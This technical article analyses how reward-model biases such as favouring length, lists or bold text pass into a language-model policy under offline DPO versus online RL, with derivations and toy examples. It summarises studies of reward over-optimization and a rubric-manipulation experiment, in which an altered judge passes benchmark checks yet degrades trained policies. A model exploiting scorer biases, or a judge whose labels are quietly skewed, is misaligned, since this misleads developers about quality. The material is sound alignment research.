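# Bias transfer from a reward model: offline DPO on scored pairs compared with online reinforcement learning

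## The two routes from a reward model to a trained policy

Developers build a chat assistant by training a language model to predict text, fine-tuning it on good example answers, and then adjusting it towards the kind of answer that people prefer. The last stage needs far more judgements than developers can cheaply collect from people, so they usually use a reward model, a second trained model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number meant to represent the answer's quality. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt.

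Reward models have biases, meaning that their scores differ systematically from the quality they are meant to measure. A typical bias is to give higher scores to longer answers, or to bulleted lists whether or not they help the reader. Training can pass such a bias to the policy by two main routes. In offline direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward model scores a fixed set of answers once, and developers train the policy on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers from that set. In online reinforcement learning (RL), the reward model scores new answers from the policy at every training step.

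### How a reward model comes to over-score lists

Fitting starts from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The usual statistical account of these picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depend only on the difference between the scores:

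$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores make the choice a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, developers adjust its parameters $\phi$ until it makes the observed picks as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ for the loser, this means minimizing

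$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs the score, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt does not change the result. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

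This loss does not separate quality from other traits that tend to go with winning. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured such traits in several collections of comparisons. In about 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Some of the longer answers were surely better, but a reward model fitted to such data can also lower its loss by scoring length directly, which is easier to learn than quality.

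To isolate the effect of format, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a pattern such as bold text or a list, removed the pattern, and had various scorers choose between the two versions. An unbiased scorer would choose the formatted version about half the time. One open Bradley-Terry reward model, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, chose the bold version in 95.5% of pairs and the list version in 68.5%. It chose the emoji version in only 15%, so a reward model can also be biased against a format.

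Very little data can produce a bias of this kind. The same researchers removed every comparison that contained lists from a training set and fitted a reward model to the rest. It favoured lists in 51% of test pairs, close to neutral. When they added comparisons in which the list version always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of comparisons favouring bold text raised the model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. They attribute the general problem to approximation error and to the use of a small group of annotators to represent all future users. Replacing the annotators with AI judges introduces other biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for models similar to the judge.

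### Online RL and the policy it aims at

A policy trained for score alone could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the fine-tuned model that training starts from. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

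The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. Beta sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a larger beta allows less change.

This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by folding the reward into the logarithm: $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, so the whole objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

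The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, gives the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and the objective is now $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled.

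The formula also shows how a reward model's bias affects the optimal policy. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the one with a list higher by $b$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the list version by $e^{b/\beta}$. If the reference model produces the two versions equally often and $b$ is 0.5, the list version's share rises from 50% to 73% with a beta of 0.5. It rises past 99% with a beta of 0.1, which pulls the policy less strongly toward the reference model.

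Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Online RL approaches the optimum in small steps instead:

1. The current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others, with the KL penalty counted in.
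4. The changed policy generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

The two dominant algorithms for online reinforcement learning are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Both use on-policy answers, which come from the policy being trained. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that estimating the KL penalty also takes fresh samples from the policy, because this form of KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs.

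### How the DPO loss follows from the same optimum

DPO starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Any reward, in other words, can be read off the policy that is optimal for it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so the uncomputable term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of the policy alone. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the part of the reward that matters is

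$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

and putting it into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the same classification problem as before, with $\hat r_\theta$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, in place of the score. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks towards zero once the winner's implicit reward is well above the loser's. DPO takes less compute and is more stable than PPO because it trains without sampling or a separate value network.

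In its original form DPO also does without a reward model, since people label the pairs. The reward model returns when developers have prompts but no human comparisons for them. Rafailov and colleagues already worked this way in one of their 2023 experiments, on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was the more positive and so supplied the label. The usual recipe today has four steps:

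1. The reference model generates several answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them all, once.
3. Developers keep the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer as a pair and discard the rest.
4. They train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.

Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt for step 1. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used one reward model, Athene-RM-8B, for both routes. They gave its raw scores to GRPO and used the same scores to pick the best and worst answers for DPO. GRPO therefore receives the size of each score, while DPO receives only the order of two answers, so a pair with a tiny gap counts the same as a pair with a huge one.

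### Iterative DPO in between

The DPO loss does not depend on who wrote the answers, so developers can repeat the process with new answers. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new answers after each round of training, and the same reward model labels them for the next round. Zhang and colleagues split 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and updated the reference model to the latest policy at each round.

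Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range from offline to online training by $s$, the number of training steps before the model that generates the answers receives the latest weights. In offline DPO, $s$ is infinite. They also ran DPO with $s$ at 100, 10 and 5, which they call semi-online, and at 1, which they call online DPO. At $s=1$, DPO gets its answers much as online RL does and differs only in how the scores enter the loss.

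| | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Reference model or another fixed source | Policy from the latest round | Current policy |
| When scoring happens | Once, before training | Once per round | At every step |
| What the loss receives | Which answer won | Which answer won | The score itself |
| Reference model | Fixed | Fixed, or replaced each round | Usually fixed |

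### When both routes end at the same policy

Both routes come from one formula, so under ideal conditions they should end at the same policy. The argument is short. Suppose that the label on each pair is random, and that $y_1$ wins with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. The DPO loss is then smallest when the policy's implied probability matches this one on every pair, which happens when

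$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The RL optimum $\pi^*$ satisfies the same equation. If the pairs connect all the answers the reference model could produce, the equations fix the ratio between any two answers' probabilities, so the policy must be $\pi^*$.

This argument depends on three conditions. The first is that the labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this explicit in its version of the theorem, which requires the data to record the true proportion of people who prefer each answer. The usual recipe breaks this condition because it always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels don't record that proportion.

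The pairs also need full support, meaning they cover every answer the reference model might give. Real datasets fall far short of this because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Without full support, many different policies can minimize the DPO loss. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO finds with a reward model fitted to a set of pairs also minimizes the DPO loss on those pairs, but that PPO would never produce some of the policies that minimize this loss.

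Finally, training has to reach the exact optimum, and the policy network has to be able to represent it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RL and DPO then perform equally well. If the network cannot represent the optimum, RL still finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO can miss it, and in some cases fresh sampling does not close the gap. If the reward model is the weak part, DPO has the advantage because it learns directly from the human comparisons. That advantage disappears in the set-up considered here, because the reward model labels DPO's pairs and the labels therefore contain its errors.

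*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with a limited policy in which perfectly optimizing DPO lowers the policy's true reward. Sampling one pair much more often than the others removes the failure, so for a limited policy, how often each pair appears matters as well as whether it appears. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) shows that both routes reach the same solution under exact optimization when there is no reference model and the reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards.

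Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence between the two methods also requires the RL optimum to give the preferred answer the higher probability. This can fail when the reference model strongly favours the worse answer. If it does so by 100 to 1, and the reward difference divided by beta is 2, the optimum still favours the worse answer by about 13 to 1. Yang and colleagues accept that the RL optimum favours the worse answer here. But their claim looks too strong, because the equation above holds whichever answer comes out ahead. With Bradley-Terry labels and an exact fit, DPO reaches the same 13 to 1 ratio. Their more useful point is that the DPO gradient weakens as the policy moves away from the reference model, so a real training run may stall with the worse answer still ahead.

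### Two kinds of error in the score

When the conditions are not met, the two routes can pass on different amounts of a reward model's error, and the outcome may depend on the kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for over-optimization, where the policy's score keeps rising while its real quality falls.

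One type of reward model error is a spurious correlation, a bias on ordinary answers such as the extra score for lists. The reference model already writes lists for some prompts and plain paragraphs for others, so even a small fixed set of scored answers will contain both, and the labels will tend to favour lists. Offline DPO and online RL both encounter this error from the first step, but they may differ in how strongly they amplify it. Zhang and colleagues expect online methods to amplify it more, arguing that a policy can change its format far more easily than it can improve its content, and that online methods keep getting new scores from the reward model as the format changes.

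The other explanation is that the reward model gives wrong scores to answers unlike its training data. No annotator ever compared such answers, so their scores are extrapolations and can be too high. A fixed set of answers from the reference model will seldom contain any. Online RL can reach them because the policy drifts as it trains and the reward model scores whatever it produces, with only the KL penalty limiting the drift. Offline DPO cannot learn from a wrong score that the reward model never gave. It gets no correct score on those answers either, so how their probability changes depends on how the network generalizes from the pairs it has seen.

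### Which route changes the policy more, and per unit of what

The comparison therefore has to use the same reward model for both routes and measure how much each changes the policy's traits. Bias transfer is the change in how often the trained policy shows a trait, caused by the reward model over-scoring that trait. Measuring it requires a control, because a policy can also use more lists after training if lists suit the prompts, or if the loss pushes further in a direction that the starting model already favoured. The control is a second policy trained in the same way with a reward model that lacks the bias, and its change in trait frequency is subtracted from that of the first policy.

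A route can also produce more bias because it trains the policy more, so the result of a comparison depends on what is held equal. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of answers that the reward model scored, which is a natural choice for anyone who pays for the scoring. But two policies trained with the same number of scored answers can end up at very different distances from the reference model. Using the same beta does not guarantee equal distances, and their runs used different values, 0.1 for DPO and an initial 0.01 for PPO.

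The two routes can also be compared by KL divergence from the reference policy. In their 2023 experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues trained each method at several strengths and plotted reward against this divergence. Plotting the frequency of lists instead of reward would show which route produces more bias at the same KL divergence.

The third unit is quality gained, and using it can reverse the conclusion drawn from the other two. Lanchantin and colleagues started from a Llama model that won 27% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against a baseline's. Its win rate rose to 53% with offline DPO, 75% with GRPO and 83% with online DPO. A developer may reasonably prefer an online method that adds more lists if it also adds much more quality. However, these win rates are adjusted for length but not for lists, and in tests by Zhang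 and colleagues GPT-4 Turbo favoured the list version with a score of 76% and the bold version with a score of 90%. Quality gained can settle the comparison only if it is measured by a gold reward, a stronger scorer treated as the truth, that does not share the bias under study.

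## What a fixed set of scored pairs keeps of the reward model's bias

In the offline recipe, the DPO loss uses only the order of the two scores in a pair, so scores of 3.4 and 2.1 have the same effect as scores of 2.2 and 2.1. The labels also don't capture the reward model's bias on answers that the reference model never sampled.

Each pair keeps only which answer scored higher, not by how much, so a strong bias and a weak one look alike in any single pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores 0.01 more than its rival should win 50.25% of the time, but the dataset always labels it the winner.

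The DPO loss on a single pair, $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$, has no minimum at any finite gap in implicit reward. It falls from 0.69 at a gap of zero to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and keeps falling. According to *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), when one answer always beats another in the data, the gap goes to infinity and the loser's probability relative to the winner's goes to zero, whatever the KL factor. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) relates the problem to DPO's removal of the learned reward function, which otherwise helps regularize training. The offline recipe has a reward model whose scores differ by finite gaps, but the labels discard those gaps, so DPO has the same problem.

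Real training runs take a limited number of steps, and each update changes the network's behaviour on many prompts at once. Pairs in which a list won therefore counteract pairs in which a list lost, and the policy's learned preference for lists depends largely on how often they win across the whole dataset.

### A list bonus sent down both routes

In a small example, the reference model uses lists in 20% of its answers. The reward model scores each answer with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, plus 1 point if the answer has a list. The policy can change only its list rate $p$, so it cannot favour one list answer over another. Beta is 1.

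In online RL the average score is $p$, since each list earns 1 point and the random part averages zero. The objective is this average minus the KL penalty:

$$p - \left[p\log\frac{p}{0.2} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.8}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p/(1-p)}{0.2/0.8} = 1$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a list, 0.25, by $e$, which gives odds of 0.68 and a list rate of 40%. This rate does not depend on the spread $s$, because the random part of the score cancels out in the average.

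For DPO, suppose developers sample two answers per prompt from the reference model and label the higher-scoring one as the winner. In 68% of pairs both answers have a list or neither has. The policy cannot shift probability between such answers, so these pairs have no effect on it. The other 32% are mixed pairs, with one list answer and one plain answer. The list answer's score exceeds the plain answer's by 1 plus the difference of two random draws, and that difference has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. The list answer therefore wins with probability

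$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Let $u$ be the implicit reward of a list answer minus that of a plain one. With beta at 1, $u$ equals the left-hand side of the RL condition above, the log of the factor by which the policy has multiplied the odds of a list. The average DPO loss on mixed pairs is

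$$-q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(u) = q$, so $u = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. DPO therefore behaves as if the list bonus were $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ instead of 1, and the trained policy's odds of a list are $0.25 \times \frac{q}{1-q}$.

| Spread $s$ | How often the list wins a mixed pair | Bonus that DPO acts on | List rate after DPO | List rate after online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
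| 4 | 57.0% | 0.28 | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 1.15 | 44% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 6.06 | 99% | 40% |

A reward model without the list bonus would leave the rate at 20% on both routes, so 20% is the control. Bias transfer is 20 percentage points for online RL at every value of $s$. For DPO it is 5, 24 or 79 points, although the reward model's bias is the same in all three cases. A smaller beta increases all of these shifts but does not change which route transfers more bias, because both routes divide their bonus by beta.

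The two routes agree when $s$ is about 1.15. The Bradley-Terry model can be read as adding random noise to the score gap and choosing the better answer if the total is positive. Winner-takes-all labels contain no such noise, but on mixed pairs, differences in the rest of the score have a similar effect. At $s = 1.15$, they add about as much randomness as Bradley-Terry assumes. The list bonus is smaller when candidates differ more than this and larger when they are nearly alike.

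### How the choice of pairs changes the transfer

The spread depends on the prompt and on how the developer samples. If a question has a short factual answer, five samples will probably have nearly the same content, so a small format bonus will determine which one scores highest. On a hard problem, where some samples are right and others wrong, correctness will determine most pairs if the reward model can detect it. The same reward model can therefore transfer much more of its bias through one set of prompts than through another.

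The usual recipe keeps the best and worst of several candidates, which makes lists win more often than they do between two random candidates. When $s$ is large compared with the bonus, the log-odds that the list wins a mixed pair are about $2m/s$, where $m$ is the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution (0.56 for $n = 2$ and 1.16 for $n = 5$). Sampling five candidates instead of two roughly doubles the bonus that DPO acts on, and at $s = 4$ it raises the policy's list rate from about 25% to about 31%.

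Dropping near ties has a similar effect. With $s = 1$, the list answer wins by at least 1 point in 50% of mixed pairs and loses by at least 1 point in 7.9%. Keeping only pairs with a gap of at least 1 point therefore raises the list answer's odds of winning from 3.2:1 to 6.4:1, and the policy's list rate rises from 44% to 61%. A wide score gap is better evidence that the reward model prefers an answer, but this preference includes the bias.

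### Labels that keep the size of the gap

Developers can restore the lost information by drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so that an answer that scores 3 more than its rival wins 95% of the time. With these labels, DPO recovers the RL optimum if the policy can reweight every answer separately and the pairs have full support. In the example, that optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e$ to the power of its score. The random part of the score has the same distribution in list and plain answers, so it scales both groups equally, and the list rate is again 40% for every $s$.

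A policy that can change only its list rate gets only part of this benefit. With Bradley-Terry labels it ends at 25% for $s = 4$, 34% for $s = 1$ and 40% for $s = 0.25$, so the inflation is gone but the dilution remains. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* explains the remaining gap by proving that DPO carries out a projection. Among the rewards that the policy can express, DPO selects the one whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Because the restricted policy can express only "list" or "no list", all other differences between two answers act as noise and pull the list's win rate towards 50%. A language model is much more flexible than this toy policy but still cannot reweight every possible answer independently, so it probably falls somewhere between the toy policy and one that can.

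Drawing labels at random also makes them noisier. A common alternative, conservative DPO, keeps both possible outcomes of each pair and weights their losses by their probabilities. If those probabilities come from the score gaps, the average loss and its minimum are the same as with randomly drawn labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead uses the probability to scale the gradient, so a pair with a probability of 0.95 counts almost fully and one with 0.55 counts for little. The same paper objects that conservative DPO fits the distribution of the data accurately but can put the policy's most likely answers in a low-reward region. That objection is reasonable if the goal is the highest reward, but a developer who wants DPO to match online RL at the same beta needs the accurate fit.

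Identity preference optimization (IPO) limits over-fitting by replacing the DPO loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed target. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), using one target for every pair strengthens the training signal from pairs with a small true gap and weakens it from pairs with a large one. In the list example with beta at 1, IPO ends at 21%, 24% and 29% for the three values of $s$, and no smaller $s$ could take it past about 29%. This prevents the jump to 99%, but the labels still don't include the size of the reward model's bonus. The limit depends on beta, and at a beta of 0.1 it would be about 97%.

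### Policies trained on labels from an altered judge

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested on real language models whether a change in the labels reaches the policy. They used the language model Qwen3-14B as a judge that picks the better of two answers according to written instructions called a rubric. The judge labelled 20,000 existing pairs in each domain twice, once under the original rubric and once under an altered one. The researchers then trained policies on each set of labels by DPO with a beta of 0.1, using the policy trained on the original labels as the control.

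Policies were trained in two settings, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each had a benchmark domain, where developers would normally check a judge, and a target domain, where they would then use it. On the target domains, the altered rubric reduced the judge's agreement with the datasets' own labels from 61.9% to 52.4% for helpfulness and from 69.8% to 62.7% for harmlessness. On the benchmark domains, agreement rose slightly.

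The policies trained on the altered labels did worse than the control policies in every comparison reported for the 8-billion-parameter models. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred their answers to the control policies' answers in only 23.9% to 43.1% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. Those trained and tested only on the target domain won 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. External reward models often scored the altered policies no higher than the models before training, and sometimes lower.

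On the benchmark domains, the altered judge agreed with the reference labels as often as the original judge, but policies trained and tested only on those domains won just 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons. Ding and colleagues explain that a check on a fixed set of comparisons measures agreement, while training depends on the whole pattern of preferences in the labels. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes but affect the policy differently, because mistakes in random directions partly cancel during training, while mistakes that all favour shorter answers push the policy towards shorter answers. In one of their examples, the altered rubric gave more weight to brevity, and the trained policy gave one-token answers to questions that needed a short explanation.

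For each prompt, Ding and colleagues used an external reward model to select the best of four answers from each policy before the comparison, so the win rates describe filtered answers. The win rates also measure overall preference, not how often a specific trait appears. The experiment had no online RL arm, so it shows that DPO passes on a judge's shift but not whether RL would have passed on more.

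### Length in offline DPO

Length is the trait studied longest in this area. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how over-optimization would appear in a method that trains no separate reward model. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave an early answer for length in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons, one of assistant dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The bias therefore came from the annotators rather than a reward model, but it reached the policy through the same DPO loss.

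The annotators slightly preferred longer answers. In the dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (short pieces of text) and rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After ordinary DPO, the policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. Runs with a smaller beta produced longer answers, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts.

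Park and colleagues then used the implicit reward to look for the source of the growth. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. Checking only the training pairs would therefore have missed most of the length bias.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and derive the DPO loss again. The result is the usual loss with one extra term, where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens:

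$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

The extra term already accounts for part of the win when the winner is longer, so the policy learns less from that pair and more from one whose winner is shorter. Policies trained with this loss wrote responses much closer in length to the starting model's. With a suitable penalty, runs at a low beta matched the average length of ordinary runs at a beta of 0.5, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on the dialogues and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. The judge, GPT-4, favours long answers, but that bias is unlikely to explain a gain at equal average length.

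The penalty also changed the course of training. Ordinary DPO on the dialogues reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. Further training increased length and KL divergence but not the win rate. The penalized run improved steadily over two passes. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO learns the easy trait first and then fails to learn subtler aspects of quality, which matches the idea that a policy picks up a scorer's simplest bias fastest.

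### A loss that estimates the bias

The length penalty has a practical weakness, since someone has to choose $\alpha$. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let the data set it, and they allow any trait that a program can read from the text. Their bias-adjusted DPO assumes that annotator $k$ sees an answer's true reward plus a personal bonus $\theta_k$ if the answer has the trait. Let $\delta$ be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it. The loss becomes

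$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

and training adjusts the policy and the bonuses together. The extra term is zero when both answers have the trait or neither has. On mixed pairs it can absorb part of the reason for a win, so the policy does not have to.

A limit of this approach is that the labels alone cannot show whether people favour lists because lists are better or because people are biased. In the list example at $s = 1$, the best fit to the labels needs a total list bonus of 1.15, but the labels don't determine how that total is split between $\theta$ and the reward. If all of it goes into $\theta$, the policy's list rate stays at 20%; if none does, the rate rises to 44%, as in ordinary DPO. Both splits predict every label equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove the general version: moving an amount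 $c$ from the shared part of $\theta$ into the reward changes no predicted judgement but multiplies the policy's odds of the trait by $e^{c/\beta}$. In their experiments, training started from the reference model with $\theta$ at zero, and the shared bias mostly went into $\theta$, so the policy stayed near the reference model's rate. A developer can instead choose a target rate, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative choice that the labels do not determine.

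They first tested the method with a bias of known size. They ended each answer in a dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators whose average bias towards certain names was about 1 in log-odds. The 0.5-billion-parameter reference model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96%, while bias-adjusted DPO raised it to only 55%. Across both traits and two model sizes, bias-adjusted DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused, with about two thirds of its KL divergence and no loss in judged quality.

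The effect was smaller with real annotators. On MultiPref, a set of 30,847 judgements by 227 people, ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 68. Bias-adjusted DPO removed about half of the increase. The rest may be justified, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore measured how much better the implicit reward predicted held-out labels on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. For the smaller model, this gap fell from 0.126 to about 0.02 or less. The penalty from Park and colleagues removed 77% to 89% of the added tokens but turned the gap negative, meaning the policy had begun to undervalue length. At its published strength, the penalty cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO.

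The annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99. Ordinary DPO made answers substantially longer but raised the smaller model's Markdown rate only from 58.3% to 61.8%, a change smaller than the uncertainty between runs. This rate is adjusted for length, so it excludes any increase due only to longer answers. Even allowing for that adjustment, two traits that the labels favour about equally can shift the policy by very different amounts. The list example, where the label odds fix the policy's shift, is therefore too simple for real models.

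The method also corrects only the traits that developers name. On the dataset with signatures, adjusting for one of the two planted traits left the other in the policy. When a reward model supplies winner-takes-all labels, answers with the trait may also win every mixed pair, in which case no finite value of $\theta$ fits best and the estimate grows without limit. At $s = 0.25$ in the list example, the list wins 99.8% of mixed pairs, so a small dataset could easily contain no exceptions.

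Xia and colleagues propose another correction, Debiased DPO, which does not require anyone to name the trait. It combines many AI-labelled pairs with a small set that people also labelled. It computes the DPO loss on the small set with each kind of label, then subtracts the difference from the loss on the large set, after adjusting for any difference in how the two sets' answers were produced. In the list example, this replaces the reward model's win rate $q$ with the human one on average. If people have no preference for lists, the policy's list rate goes back to 20%. In Xia and colleagues' experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the method performed close to a policy trained entirely on human labels. The correction is only as reliable as the human comparisons, and with few of them the estimated difference is noisy.

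## What DPO does with answers the pairs do not cover

A fixed set of scored pairs keeps out the reward model's errors on answers that nobody sampled. But DPO training also changes the probability of answers that appear in no pair, and the loss does not control how those probabilities change.

### An answer that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and beta is 1. The reward model scores $y_1$ at 1 and $y_2$ at 0. The dataset compares only these two, and $y_1$ wins 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The third answer, $y_3$, should score −1.

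Online RL samples $y_3$ a third of the time at the start, so the reward model has to score it. If it correctly gives −1, the optimal policy writes $y_3$ 9% of the time. If it wrongly gives 3, the share is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^1+e^0+e^3} = \frac{20.1}{23.8} = 84\%$$

The wrong score therefore transfers 75 percentage points of bias.

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. It is lowest when $y_1$ is $e$ times as likely as $y_2$, whatever the share of $y_3$, so that share depends on how the policy is built. If each answer has its own logit (the number that the policy turns into a probability), gradient descent raises the logit of $y_1$ by 0.5, lowers that of $y_2$ by 0.5 and does not change that of $y_3$. The share of $y_3$ ends at 31%, as if the reward model had scored it 0.5, halfway between the other two. It would be 31% whether the reward model would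 have given $y_3$ a 3 or a −1, so the bias transfer from that score is zero. But $y_3$ is a bad answer, and its share should be 9%.

With winner-takes-all labels, $y_1$ wins every comparison, so the gap between the logits of $y_1$ and $y_2$ keeps growing, and $y_1$ takes probability from both $y_2$ and $y_3$. At a gap of 5, the probability of $y_3$ has fallen to 7.5%.

A language model does not have a separate logit for each answer. A policy with a single parameter $\theta$ is at the other extreme. It adds $\theta$ to an answer's logit for every extra 100 words. If $y_1$ is 100 words longer than $y_2$, DPO sets $\theta$ to 1, because this reproduces the 73% win rate of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The share of $y_3$ then depends only on its length.

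| Training | Share of $y_1$ | Share of $y_2$ | Share of $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, $y_3$ scored −1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| RL, $y_3$ scored 3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |
| DPO, separate logits | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| DPO, length parameter, $y_3$ 100 words shorter than $y_2$ | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| DPO, length parameter, $y_3$ 300 words longer than $y_2$ | 11% | 4% | 84% |

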